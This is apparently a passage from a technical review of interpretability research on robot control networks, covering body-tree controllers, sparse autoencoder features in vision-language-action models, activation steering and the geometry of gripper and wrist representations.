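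The layout caused the improvement, in the sense that the learning rule and the number of active cells were the same in both versions. It is less clear whether the layout helped because it resembles the lander. Four blocks arranged in a T share only three borders, compared with four in a square, so the T also reduces communication between zones.

The results with long-range links fit this explanation. Adding direct links between the three engine zones lowered the success rate to 77.4% in the square and 85.4% in the T, and the T with these links was not significantly better than the plain square. Perhaps the zones simply work better with less mixing. A T with actions assigned to its blocks at random would help settle this, but it was not among the four versions the team compared.

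### Features carried along the skeleton

*Body Schema Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the only controller for physical robots among the three systems. It gives features positions on the kinematic tree, the branching chain of joints and rigid links that makes up a robot's body. Each joint and link has its own token, and two links are neighbours if a joint connects them.

The design copies the way engineers calculate where a robot's hand is. They start at the base and work outwards, multiplying the pose of each link by the motion of the next joint to get the pose of the next link. The controller does something similar with learned features. In its simplest form, the feature passed from a parent link to a child link is

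L_parent · G(ϑ), with G(ϑ) = exp(ϑ ξ̂).

Here ϑ is a number computed from the joint's token, and ξ̂ describes a learned screw motion, which combines a turn about an axis with a slide along it. The full version mixes several of these transformations and adds the result to the child's existing feature. Each joint token also retrieves information from the camera image, then guides the model as it refines that joint's action from noise.

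On nine simulated tasks with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the controller succeeded in 221 of 270 trials. Ψ₀, a pretrained humanoid model with 75 times as many parameters, succeeded in 220, and Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation-learning method, in 111. On a real G1, the three scored 16, 13 and 3 out of 20. The controller also did better than two others of the same size on three tasks with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, although its success rates there were only 17% to 34%.

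Zhang and colleagues then replaced parts of the controller on three of the simulated tasks, with 30 trials per task. The U-Net in the table is the network that Diffusion Policy uses to refine actions. DINOv2 is a pretrained image encoder, and ResNet-18 is a smaller one that they trained from scratch.

| Action network | Image input | Pick, walk and place | Walk, bend and pick | Handover | Total (of 90) |
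|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tree | DINOv2, queried by each body part | 23 | 28 | 24 | 75 |
| Body tree | DINOv2, one summary for all parts | 18 | 24 | 18 | 60 |
| Body tree | ResNet-18, one summary | 10 | 8 | 13 | 31 |
| U-Net | DINOv2, one summary | 5 | 0 | 19 | 24 |
| U-Net | ResNet-18, one summary | 6 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

With the same DINOv2 summary as input, replacing the body tree with a U-Net reduced the total from 60 to 24, even though the U-Net had five times as many parameters. The entire drop came from the two tasks that combined walking with handling an object. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 24 successes to 0 is hard to explain by chance.

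This is good evidence that building in body structure can help a controller, but weaker evidence about the arrangement of the tree, because the U-Net also lacks the screw motions and the separate token for each joint. One could test the arrangement alone by keeping both features and attaching the joints to the wrong parents.

Other comparisons suggest that a network needs more than information about which body parts connect. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks to calculate link poses from joint angles, then tested them on angles outside the training range. Networks that used the robot's body graph without this kind of motion calculation had at least 11 times the error of the screw-based network. The Rodrigues Network, which builds in how rotations combine along the body, solved only 123 of the 270 simulated trials, so correct kinematics do not guarantee success either.

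During training, the commands for different body parts came to depend on different visual information. In a task that involved carrying a box, the box covered 10% to 15% of the image but accounted for 31% to 46% of the visual sensitivity of the arm, hand and waist commands. The commands for moving the robot's base depended on the whole scene. In a U-Net that could query the same image patches, all the commands depended on nearly the same ones. Blanking the tenth of the image to which an upper-body part was most sensitive changed that part's commands 3.7 to 7.0 times as much as blanking random patches.

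The designers decided which token belonged to which joint and which links were neighbours, so the map of the body itself was not learned. A token assigned to one joint also need not respond mainly to that joint. Every token starts with all the joint readings and the whole candidate action, so the elbow's token could also carry information about the wrist. One could test this by moving one joint at a time and checking whether tokens close together on the tree respond more alike than distant ones. The test would need an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, because passing features from link to link makes neighbours somewhat alike before any learning.

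## What do sparse autoencoders find about the body in robot controllers?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pick out recurring patterns in a network's activations without labels, so they could reveal any features tuned to posture, even in a controller trained only to act. Four studies from 2026 trained SAEs on VLAs. They found features for grasping an object, carrying it and moving the gripper in a certain direction, and a great many for particular memorized episodes. The closest to a posture feature was one that was active while the arm was in its starting pose.

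None of the four studies reports a feature tuned to the angle of one joint, or features arranged in the same order as the parts of the body. This is only weak evidence against such features, because the studies named their features after events, objects and movements. Several of the methods would have missed a feature for a bent elbow even if it existed.

### Why single units are hard to read

A controller has to represent far more quantities than a single layer has units. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, called superposition, in which each unit carries parts of many quantities and each quantity is spread over many units.

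Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three things: a bent elbow, a closing gripper and a mug in view. It can give each of them a direction in activation space, 120° apart:

elbow (1, 0), gripper (−0.5, 0.87), mug (−0.5, −0.87).

The first unit now responds to all three, so its tuning is hard to interpret. But if only one is present, it can still be identified from the direction of the activity.

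### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. The version that Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained on robot controllers is a good example. For an activation h with d entries, an encoder scores each of m features and keeps only the k highest scores:

z = TopKₖ(Wₑ(h − b)).

Each row of Wₑ is the direction of one feature, b is a learned offset, and TopK sets all the other scores to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the features that are left, each weighted by its score:

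ĥ = Wₑᵀz + b.

Training adjusts Wₑ and b to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Grant and colleagues used k = 64 and a dictionary 4 or 8 times as large as the layer. The action expert of π0.5 has d = 1,024, so its dictionary has 4,096 or 8,192 features, and at most 1.6% of them are active for any one token.

In the toy layer, let b be zero and k be 1. If the gripper signal has a strength of 0.8, the two units' activations are (−0.4, 0.69), and the three directions score −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. TopK keeps the 0.8, and the decoder reproduces the activations exactly. If the elbow and gripper signals are both at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the elbow and gripper features score 0.5 each. Even with k = 2, the decoder returns an activation half as large as the real one.

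The method therefore works best when few of the things a layer represents are present at once. It suits brief events such as grasps better than joint angles, because every joint always has an angle. A feature could still respond only to a narrow range of angles, but training does not require this.

Some features stop responding to anything during training. To revive them, Grant and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which asks inactive features to rebuild whatever the active ones missed:

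L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) ‖r − r̂‖², with r = h − ĥ,

where r̂ is a reconstruction of r from the 512 highest-scoring inactive features. Each SAE learned from 500,000 activations, which came from about 10,000 passes through a controller with 50 action tokens each.

A sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of directions, or features, without labels. Usually a person finds the moments when a feature is most active, watches the video and writes down what those moments have in common. Grant and colleagues automated this step by scoring each feature against each concept, such as "open" or "bowl". They calculated how many standard deviations the feature's activity differed by between tasks that involve the concept and tasks that do not, then multiplied this by how often the feature was among the 64 active ones. Because the score compares tasks, a feature for an elbow angle that occurs equally in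 every task would score close to zero on every concept.

### Grasps, task phases and remembered episodes

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. In π0.5, they covered four layers of the backbone and four of the action expert. Each π0.5 SAE had only as many features as its layer has units, because larger dictionaries left many features unused. The OpenVLA SAEs had half as many features as their layers have units. Before training, the researchers averaged the activations of all tokens at each time step.

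The clearest features followed the stages of handling an object. One version of π0.5 was fine-tuned on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. In its backbone, one feature was active when the robot grasped an object or put it down, another while it carried the object, and a third when the gripper was lined up above its target. A second version was trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real Franka arms. It had a feature that was active when the robot pinched thin things such as plate edges and towels, and about half as active when it gripped a can or a block. This feature may follow how far the gripper is open, which is a small part of the body's configuration. It could also respond to the objects' appearance, since thin and thick objects look different to the cameras.

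Most features were much narrower. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it belongs to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. They sorted 30 features by hand and used them to fit a formula that could sort the rest. For LIBERO, the formula is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

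Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. The other three are averages over those episodes: o is how many times the feature switches on, a is its peak activity, and ℓ is the length of each active spell as a fraction of the episode. A feature that switches on several times in nearly every episode counts as general.

| Controller | Training data | Features | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
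| π0.5, backbone | LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, backbone | DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA | Part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |

Memorised features can still be interpretable. In a random sample of 120 features, Swann and colleagues could give a plausible meaning to 95, and many of these represented a particular scene. The lower share of memorised features for DROID fits the idea that varied data produces more general features, since the DROID sample had 1,545 different instructions and LIBERO had 40.

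### A feature for the starting pose

The formula has a limitation that matters for posture. Feature 1939, in the backbone of the LIBERO version, was active in 73% of episodes, always within the first 20 time steps, whatever the scene or task. Swann and colleagues think it represents the arm's "home" position, which all the LIBERO scenes share. It is the only feature they describe as representing a pose of the arm.

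The formula nevertheless classed it as memorised. With o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and ℓ = 0.127, the sum in the brackets is −1.02, so P(general) is 0.27. Even if the feature had been active in every episode, P(general) would have been only 0.37. A feature that activates weakly and only once per episode cannot be classed as general. A feature for an arm posture might well activate this way, since an arm reaching for one object may pass through a given posture only once. The memorised share could therefore include more posture features that nobody inspected.

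It is also unclear whether feature 1939 responds to posture. At the start of an episode, the arm is in its home position, but the objects are also untouched and the wrist camera views the table from its usual height. Starting the arm in a different pose, or returning it to the home position halfway through a task, would separate these explanations.

The features of the action experts looked alike in the DROID and LIBERO versions, even though the two output different commands. The DROID version outputs joint positions, so it seems more likely to have joint features, while the LIBERO version outputs changes in the gripper's pose. In both, the features switched on and off with the phases of the task, and Swann and colleagues interpret them as characteristic directions of motion. This comparison uses plots of the most active features in single episodes, so it is only weak evidence that the type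 of command matters little.

### What averaging over tokens removes

Averaging the tokens may have hidden some of what π0.5 represents about its body. Its joint readings enter the backbone as a few text tokens, and the average included 768 image tokens, so a pattern specific to the joint readings would contribute very little. Averaging also discards where in the image something happened.

Grant and colleagues measured how much averaging over tokens can matter by putting SAEs into running controllers. At each step, they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. One kind of SAE encoded each token separately, while the other encoded the average of the tokens and used the same reconstruction for all of them. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, averaged over the layers they tested. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens.

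| Controller | Part tested | No SAE | Each token separately | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Language model | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | Action transformer | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | Action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Action transformer | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, the 50 action tokens represent 50 successive moments of the upcoming movement. Averaging makes them identical, which erases the difference between the approach and the grasp. The averaged SAEs still explained more than 95% of the variance in their input, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an SAE has kept the information the controller needs.

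X-VLA and GR00T's tolerance of averaged tokens is less certain than the table suggests. In single matched tests with averaged tokens, X-VLA succeeded 3.3% of the time and GR00T 2% when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. When the SAE's edit was added to the original activations instead, X-VLA succeeded 100% of the time and GR00T 82%. The paper is inconsistent about which method produced the averages in the table. It does not test the gentler method, adding the edit, on π0.5.

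In the backbone of π0.5, averaging activations in layers 0 to 12 reduced the success rate to zero, while averaging them in the last four layers left it at 60% to 85%. The features that Swann and colleagues describe in most detail come from layer 5. Their robot kept working because they never replaced its activations, but their SAE probably never received some of the information that this layer carries.

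Grant and colleagues encoded tokens separately and also found no posture features. They trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs and identified 79 concepts, including actions such as putting and pushing, and objects such as bowls and stoves. In one test on π0.5, removing features chosen for their link to a concept left success at 93%, while removing features chosen because they tracked the gripper commands lowered it by 14 percentage points. Features that track movement may therefore affect the controller's success more than features linked to named concepts. But these commands described the gripper's motion, so the test provides no evidence about joints.

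Grant and colleagues also recorded whole activations from the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote them into the same layers during a different task. The robot followed the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In 50 trials with a real UR10e arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 cm after the recording, and the arm went to the old location every time.

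They conclude that the action expert holds a movement tied to coordinates in the workspace. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the swap is made in the final layers before the output. With the same starting noise, it reproduces the recorded action exactly, so the robot is almost certain to repeat the movement. Repeating the movement also reproduces both the joint angles and the gripper's path, so the result can't show which of them the network represents.

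### Features tied to events

Choosing features by watching videos is slow, and the person watching may see what they expect. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (May 2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues started from the robot's movements instead. They reduced each gripper path to the few points needed to redraw it with straight lines. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a change of direction. They then grouped similar points within a task, using the camera images, the gripper's position and state, and the time since the start, and ranked every SAE feature by whether its activity jumped, rose or fell at these events.

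This method cannot find a feature for the elbow alone, because it registers no event when the elbow swings and the gripper stays still. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give the example of an object slipping in the gripper.

To test whether the top-ranked features matter, they set one feature at a time to zero and left the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z),

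where Dec is the decoder and z′ is the list of scores with that feature removed. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features that were active at least some of the time.

| Part of the controller | Layer | No edit | Event feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, backbone | 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
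| π0.5, action expert | 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5, action expert | 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 73.0% |
| π0.5, action expert | 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, removing features tied to events lowered success by 19 points, while removing features with high average activity lowered it by only about 4. This is good evidence that the event features contribute to the task. In π0.5's action expert, removing features chosen only for high activity did as much damage as removing event features, so the action expert apparently depends on all of its most active features, whatever they represent. In the backbone, removing any single feature made little difference.

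When an SAE's reconstruction replaced OpenVLA's activations in layer 0, 16 or 24, success fell to almost zero, even though the reconstruction explained at least 99.8% of the variance in layers 16 and 24. Because OpenVLA outputs its actions as tokens, a small reconstruction error can make it choose the wrong token, and the errors build up as the robot moves. Grant and colleagues found the same failure in every layer they tested except the last.

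### Names tested on new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues ran the strictest test of feature names. They built monitors to detect when a robot is about to fail, and one that used only named features did about as well as one that used all the activations. They studied OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, which controls two arms and has an action expert. Their SAEs encoded each token separately and had four times as many features as the layer has units. Instead of using TopK, they penalised the total activity of the features, usually setting the penalty so that about 50 were active at a time.

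Each feature could receive a name from a fixed list of concepts. Suppose a feature is active on 200 video frames, and the gripper is about to close in 190 of them. Its precision for "gripper closing next" is 190/200, or 0.95. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames in total, the feature's recall is 190/1,000, or 0.19. A name needed a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05, both on the episodes used to choose it and on separate episodes.

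On four LIBERO tasks, lasting names for SAE features in π0.5 covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single units and 8 to 11 for random directions. In OpenVLA, neither units nor random directions received any lasting names. This is strong evidence that SAEs can separate quantities that single units mix. The advantage was smaller for upcoming movements in LingBot-VLA, where names for features covered 28 or 29 such concepts in one task and names for units covered up to 25.

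Ahmed and colleagues argue that the earlier work found a high share of memorised features because it averaged the tokens and named features by eye. They are probably right that better methods find more features that carry over to new episodes. But their results for OpenVLA look similar to the earlier ones. In each OpenVLA SAE, at most 59 of the 16,384 features (0.4%) kept a name at new starting positions, and Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% of OpenVLA's features as general. The two figures measure different things, though, and some unnamed features may be general but match nothing on the list.

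The concepts on the list covered the gripper or hand, the phase of the task, what was happening to the object, and the direction of movement. On the physical robot, a Franka arm with a six-joint hand, they included the arm's motion along each axis and whether the hand was open, half-closed or closed. The state of the hand is part of body configuration, but the concepts divided it into only two or three levels. The list did not include posture, so even a feature that followed the elbow angle perfectly could not have been labeled as doing so.

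By the final round of refinement, an action expert's input is already close to the finished action, so a feature that seems to represent the arm's movement may just be repeating that input. In the study's physical robot controller, 57% to 59% of the variance in the action expert at that point was a copy of the action. In the first round, when the input was still noise, no SAE feature kept a name. Swann and colleagues also recorded their action experts in the final round, so the same doubt applies to the directions of motion they saw there.

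### Steering with features

A feature can match an event perfectly without affecting what the robot does, so Swann and colleagues tested two of their clearest features by adding each feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards. Adding the feature for lining up above an object made the robot move to the object and hover there without picking it up. Adding the feature for carrying made it skip the grasp and go straight to where the object belonged, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had the same effect in three tasks.

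Swann and colleagues compared these runs only with unsteered ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much effect a random feature would have had. In a separate test, random features at high strength also displaced the gripper, most of all in the first layer of the action expert. Random interference is unlikely to make the gripper hover over the right object, but a change in the gripper's position alone would prove little. Many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering.

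Ahmed and colleagues used stronger controls. They held a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activity while OpenVLA performed a task that had not been used to name the feature. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 cm from its normal path. Other features held at the same relative strength, and random directions of equal size in activation space, raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points.

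In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. A feature that was active before movements in the +x direction reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature's label accurately described when it was active, including in new episodes. Linear probes trained to predict the movement also pointed the wrong way. When Ahmed and colleagues instead chose a feature by its calculated effect on the action, it raised the share of +x steps to 100%, although its activity was weakly correlated with movements in the −x direction. The robot also stopped completing the task. The features that best predict a movement may therefore not be the ones that produce it, so a map of the body based on when features are active could differ from one based on their effects on movement.

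Smaller changes can alter the robot's movement without making it fail the task. Jin and colleagues scaled single features in π0.5's action expert to 1.5 times their normal activity. Scaling one feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and scaling another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. The first feature was sampled at random, so its link to lifting did not come from the event ranking. On a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing a feature in the last layer left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction. The team kept the changes small because stronger ones had made the arm unstable in simulation.

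Controllers differ widely in how well they tolerate changes to their features. When Grant and colleagues multiplied features by −3, the success rate fell by 84 percentage points in π0.5's action expert but by only 6 in OpenVLA-OFT. Removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of their tests, depending on the controller. Multiplying an inactive feature does nothing, so this method can miss features that would affect behavior if activated.

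Steering does not require an SAE. In 2025, Häon, Stocking and colleagues worked directly with the units of the feed-forward layers. According to Swann and colleagues, they matched each unit's output direction to words in the language model's vocabulary and grouped units with related words, such as those for higher and lower or faster and slower. Grant and colleagues report that holding such units at fixed values changed the speed and lift height of OpenVLA and of π0-FAST, another VLA. Yet no feed-forward unit in OpenVLA received a name in Ahmed and colleagues' test, so units can evidently be useful for steering even when their own activity has no clear meaning.

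All of these experiments measured what the gripper did or whether the task succeeded. To find a feature for posture, someone would have to record the joints as well and check whether steering can move the elbow while the gripper stays where it is.

### Are the features in the order of the body?

None of the four studies reports a topographic order among its features or tests for one. The features are numbered arbitrarily, so a feature's number does not indicate its place in any order. Action Atlas, an online browser from Grant and colleagues, groups features into clusters, but any order there would come from sorting the features after training, so it would not be evidence of a map.

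One of the features Ahmed and colleagues found in π0.5 responded to image patches that showed the robot's arm. When it was active, the patch contained the arm 92% of the time, compared with 4% for a guess from the patch's position alone. This does not show a body map, because the layout of the patches comes from the camera, and the feature marks the arm as a whole without separating the upper arm, forearm and wrist.

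The features could still have ordered tuning, with one active when the elbow is around 20°, another around 40°, and so on. Researchers could test this by moving one joint slowly through its range while holding the others fixed, and plotting which features become active.

Small controllers might be the easiest place to try this. Kuosmanen's open toolkit is for small policies of a type called ACT, in which the joint state is a single token. An SAE trained only on that token would receive all the joint readings, without hundreds of image tokens dominating its training data. Grant and colleagues used an ACT policy with 80 million parameters as a control, but trained no SAEs on it. It outputs 14 joint values, seven for each arm, which should make it more likely to represent joints than a VLA that outputs gripper poses. However, because one token holds all the joints, any spatial order would have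 to be among the units inside that token, and those units have no positions.

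## What shape does arm configuration take in activation space?

The sparse autoencoders learned from recordings of ordinary tasks, in which many things change at once. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead moves one thing at a time, such as the gripper or a single joint, and traces the resulting activations. The gripper's position occupies a nearly undistorted three-dimensional space in MolmoBot's backbone, and the roll of the wrist follows an open curve in the action expert. Nobody seems to have traced all the joints of an arm together, so the shape of a whole posture is still unknown.

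### Readability and realised geometry

The study separates two properties that are easy to confuse. A variable is readable if some function from a chosen class recovers it from the activations with a small enough error. If a linear probe is enough, the variable is linearly readable. Its realised geometry is the shape that the activations trace when the variable changes and everything else stays the same. For a variable z with the value v, and fixed values c for all the others, the average activation is

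φ(v; c) = E[a | z = v, other variables = c].

The realised geometry is the set of these points for every possible v, together with the rule that matches points to values. It might be two points for a gripper that is either open or closed, or a curve for an angle.

The study's own example is a helix:

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

As t grows, the activations trace a spiral in three dimensions. A probe that returns the first coordinate recovers t without error, but it would be just as accurate if the other two coordinates traced any other shape.

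The difference matters for steering. At t = 0 the activation is (0, 1, 0). To make it represent t = π, someone might add (π, 0, 0), which lies along the direction the probe reads. The result is (π, 1, 0), and the probe returns π. But the nearest point on the helix is the one for t = π, (π, −1, 0), which is two units away. The later layers therefore receive an activation that the network never produces by itself, and they may not treat it as π. Steering along a curve requires a different vector at each point.

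### The gripper's position

To measure the shape that position takes in activation space, the team teleported the arm and the target object in 945 simulated scenes. In each scene, the team chose ten random gripper positions from a box-shaped region in front of the robot and paired each with five placements of the object. MolmoBot's backbone received new images after every move, and the team fitted linear probes to its activations for the x, y and z coordinates.

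Probes reached an R² of 0.92 for the gripper at layer 20 and 0.75 for the target object at layer 21. Table heights differ between scenes, so a probe can gain some accuracy just by distinguishing scenes. When the team removed each scene's average, the gripper's score stayed at 0.92 but the object's fell to 0.57.

Accuracy rose as the team let the probe use one, two and then three dimensions, and the study concludes that three are necessary and sufficient. Only the finding that three are necessary is informative, because a linear probe with three outputs cannot use more than three dimensions. The activations could also vary with the gripper's position in other directions, as the helix does.

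More interestingly, the activations roughly preserve relative distances. The team took pairs of states in which only the gripper had moved and compared its displacement in the room with the shift in the activations. In the backbone, a rotation with uniform scaling fitted this relation well, so moving the gripper 10 cm upwards shifts the activations about as much as moving it 10 cm sideways. Straight gripper paths also stayed nearly straight, which is less surprising because the team had chosen the subspace by fitting a linear probe, and a subspace from which position is linearly readable tends to show straight paths as straight.

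The action expert, which receives the joint readings, holds a copy that can be read out more accurately but is more distorted in shape. Its probe had an R² of 0.998 and an error of 1.1 cm. A general linear map predicted the shifts with a relative error of 0.04, compared with 0.29 for a rotation with uniform scaling, so the copy is stretched more in some directions than in others.

None of this depends on the layout of the image. The probe recovered the gripper's position best from the short text labels that introduce each camera picture, and these tokens have no position in the picture. The target's code also behaves like a set of coordinates. The occupancy map added nothing beyond the target's true position. A readout of table position fitted to all the visible objects failed to follow the target as it moved within a scene, while one fitted to the target alone succeeded with the fixed camera.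 A map of the workspace would presumably have worked for any object on the table.

It is less clear whether these results reflect the gripper's position or the arm's joint angles. The team used inverse kinematics to place the arm, so the joint angles changed whenever the gripper's position did, and they never moved the elbow while keeping the gripper still.

A single quantity can also be split across directions. The backbone represents the distance from the gripper to the target along one direction when it is under 15 cm and along another, almost perpendicular direction (cosine 0.04) when it is longer. Erasing 32 directions that carried the long distances cut R² for those distances from 0.84 to nearly zero, but R² for the short distances was still 0.71. The fitting method does not explain the split, because probes for the two ranges were almost parallel when fitted to artificial data that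 encoded distance along one direction. If a joint angle were split in this way, a single probe fitted across its whole range could easily miss it.

### Turning one joint

The team swept only one joint by itself, the wrist roll. From one starting pose, it set this joint to 39 angles between −172.8° and +172.8°, kept the other six joints fixed, redrew the camera images and recorded activations from layer 9 of the action expert. The two ends of the sweep are physically only 14° apart, but their activations are far apart, so the activations form an open arc rather than a circle.

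The two ends may stay apart in activation space because the joint can never complete a turn, so nothing in training required them to meet. Another possible reason is that the action expert receives the angle as a plain number, which is very different at the two ends of the joint's range even though the wrist looks nearly the same.

In simulation, the team turned the wrist through several full circles by setting joint values far beyond the physical limit. After each circle the images were identical to the first ones, and only the joint reading had changed. The backbone's activation returned exactly to its starting point because its inputs were the same. The action expert's activation was 28.8 units from its start after one turn and did not return on later turns. The action expert therefore encodes the joint reading it receives, not the appearance of the wrist.

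The study attributes the arc mainly to the joint limits, though it also mentions the raw angle reading. That input format alone could explain the arc. Training the same controller on the cosine and sine of each joint angle would help decide between the two explanations, because the cosine and sine, unlike the raw angle, return to their starting values after a full turn.

The image-only backbone encodes the wrist weakly. For the hand's full orientation in three dimensions, its best R² was 0.31, compared with 0.87 in the action expert. In a sweep from −156° to +176°, the backbone's activations ended close to where they began, but they did not form a clean circle.

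One other experiment came closer to sweeping the whole arm. The team tilted the gripper by 30° and rotated the direction of the tilt around the vertical axis, keeping the gripper within 5 cm of its starting position while the rest of the arm changed configuration. Joint limits stopped the movement after 228° of the circle. The activations again formed an open arc, but this adds little evidence against a circle, because 228° of a perfect circle would also look open.

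The activations in the real sweep hint at how the units are tuned. Two principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most, captured 94% of the variation. In the toy row of 91 elbow units, each active over a range of only 20°, two components would capture less than half. Most of the variation in the real sweep therefore comes from units that change gradually over much of the movement, more like the cosine and sine pair than like a narrow bump of activity passing from unit to unit.

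The tilt experiment still follows only one path through the space of arm postures. That space has seven dimensions if the seven joints vary independently, and its image in activation space could fold or stretch anywhere away from the path. The study includes no sweep of the elbow or shoulder alone and no probe for all seven joint angles. It also doesn't test for order across units, which can't be inferred from the shapes.

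### The same shapes on real robots

The team repeated part of the work on DROID recordings of real arms, with MolmoBot, π0.5 and another VLA called MolmoAct2. Over 100 episodes, the gripper's position had an R² of 0.78 to 0.92 in the three controllers. The wrist's angle had an R² of 0.52 to 0.69. (Here that angle was the gripper's rotation about the vertical, which depends on several joints.)

This is good evidence that the hand's position is readable outside simulation. It is weaker evidence that controllers compute it from images, because the team read the action expert in MolmoBot this time and the backbone in π0.5, and both receive the joint readings.

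The team also aligned the controllers' activations with one another by rotation and scaling. The aligned activations matched better than shuffled data did, most closely for the gripper's opening and least closely for the wrist. The team acknowledges that part of this agreement comes from the method, because they had fitted every controller's coordinates to the same labels.

In one extra recording, an operator rolled the wrist joint of a real arm between −79° and +84°. The activations of π0.5 and MolmoAct2 traced a rough semicircle in both the backbone and the action expert. In π0.5's action expert, the arc appeared only when the team kept the starting noise fixed and used activations from the third of the ten refinement rounds. With new noise each time and activations from the final round, no arc was visible. The sweep covered only 163°, so the curve could not have closed. The recording therefore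 supports a smooth curve but gives little evidence about whether a full turn would return to its start.

### Editing the wrist angle

A shape in activation space might be a by-product that the controller never uses. To test this, the team wrote a false wrist angle into the action expert.

On an arc, adding one fixed vector does not advance the angle at every point. The team therefore trained a small autoencoder to map the activations onto an exact circle, where turning by 20° is the same operation everywhere. The team imposed this circle as a tool rather than finding it in the controller. To apply a rotation, they encoded the current activation, turned the point on the circle, decoded it, and added the difference between the turned and unturned versions to the original activation.

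Across 28 edits of ±20° and ±40° in seven simulated scenes, the commanded wrist movement was in the opposite direction to the edit, at 0.33° for every degree written. A 40° edit produced a turn of about 13°. When the team kept the edit in place for 32 steps, the corrections added up, and the wrist ended 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle away in the opposite direction.

This is how a feedback controller should respond to a false reading. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the thermostat cools the room. The study calls such a change a belief edit because it alters the network's estimate of where the wrist is, not the command itself. The experiment is small and covers rotation about only one axis. But a random disturbance would be unlikely to reverse direction whenever the edit did, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the controller uses the wrist angle it represents.

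Perceived movement matters as well as posture. MolmoBot normally receives the current images and a second set from eight steps earlier. One test replaced the earlier set with a copy of the current images, as if the arm had stopped. The share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points while the arm was reaching and fell by 68 percentage points while it was placing an object. The arm's posture was the same in both conditions.

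### Editing the gripper command

For the gripper, the team started from the output. It searched for a vector δ that would reverse the gripper command when added to layer 32 of the action expert, while the arm stayed still. The search minimised

L(δ) = w_g (g − g*)² + w_a (q − q₀)² + w_s (Δq)² + λ‖δ‖²,

averaged over the steps of the action chunk. Here g is the gripper command and g* the desired one, q is the commanded joint angles and q₀ the current ones, and Δq is the change in q from one step to the next. The method, called pullback, comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They also trace curves more directly. For a simulated car on a hill, they averaged the activations at each of 100 positions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

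Activations form one cloud when the gripper is open and another when it is closed, and each successful vector pointed from its own cloud towards the other. The search used only the output, so it did not guarantee this result. About 70% of the variation among the vectors lay along one direction. Moving along that direction alone also disturbed the arm joints, and avoiding this required more dimensions.

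The wrist and gripper results differ partly because the team optimised the gripper edits to change the command but built the wrist edit without reference to any output. A pullback for the wrist command might well find a direction that turns the wrist the intended way. The gripper results also describe commands that the network produced but the robot did not carry out.

The upcoming gripper command is readable in the backbone but hard to influence from there. Probes could predict it with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20, but by layer 28, edits to the backbone reversed it no more often than control edits did. This may be because each layer of the action expert reads the backbone at its own depth, so a late change reaches only the expert's last few layers.

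### Probes in other controllers

Other probe studies also show that the hand's pose can be read from activations, but they don't measure the shape it takes in activation space. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, π0.5 and its relatives π0 and π0-FAST. They averaged the backbone's tokens at each layer, fitted a separate linear probe for every quantity and kept the score from the best layer.

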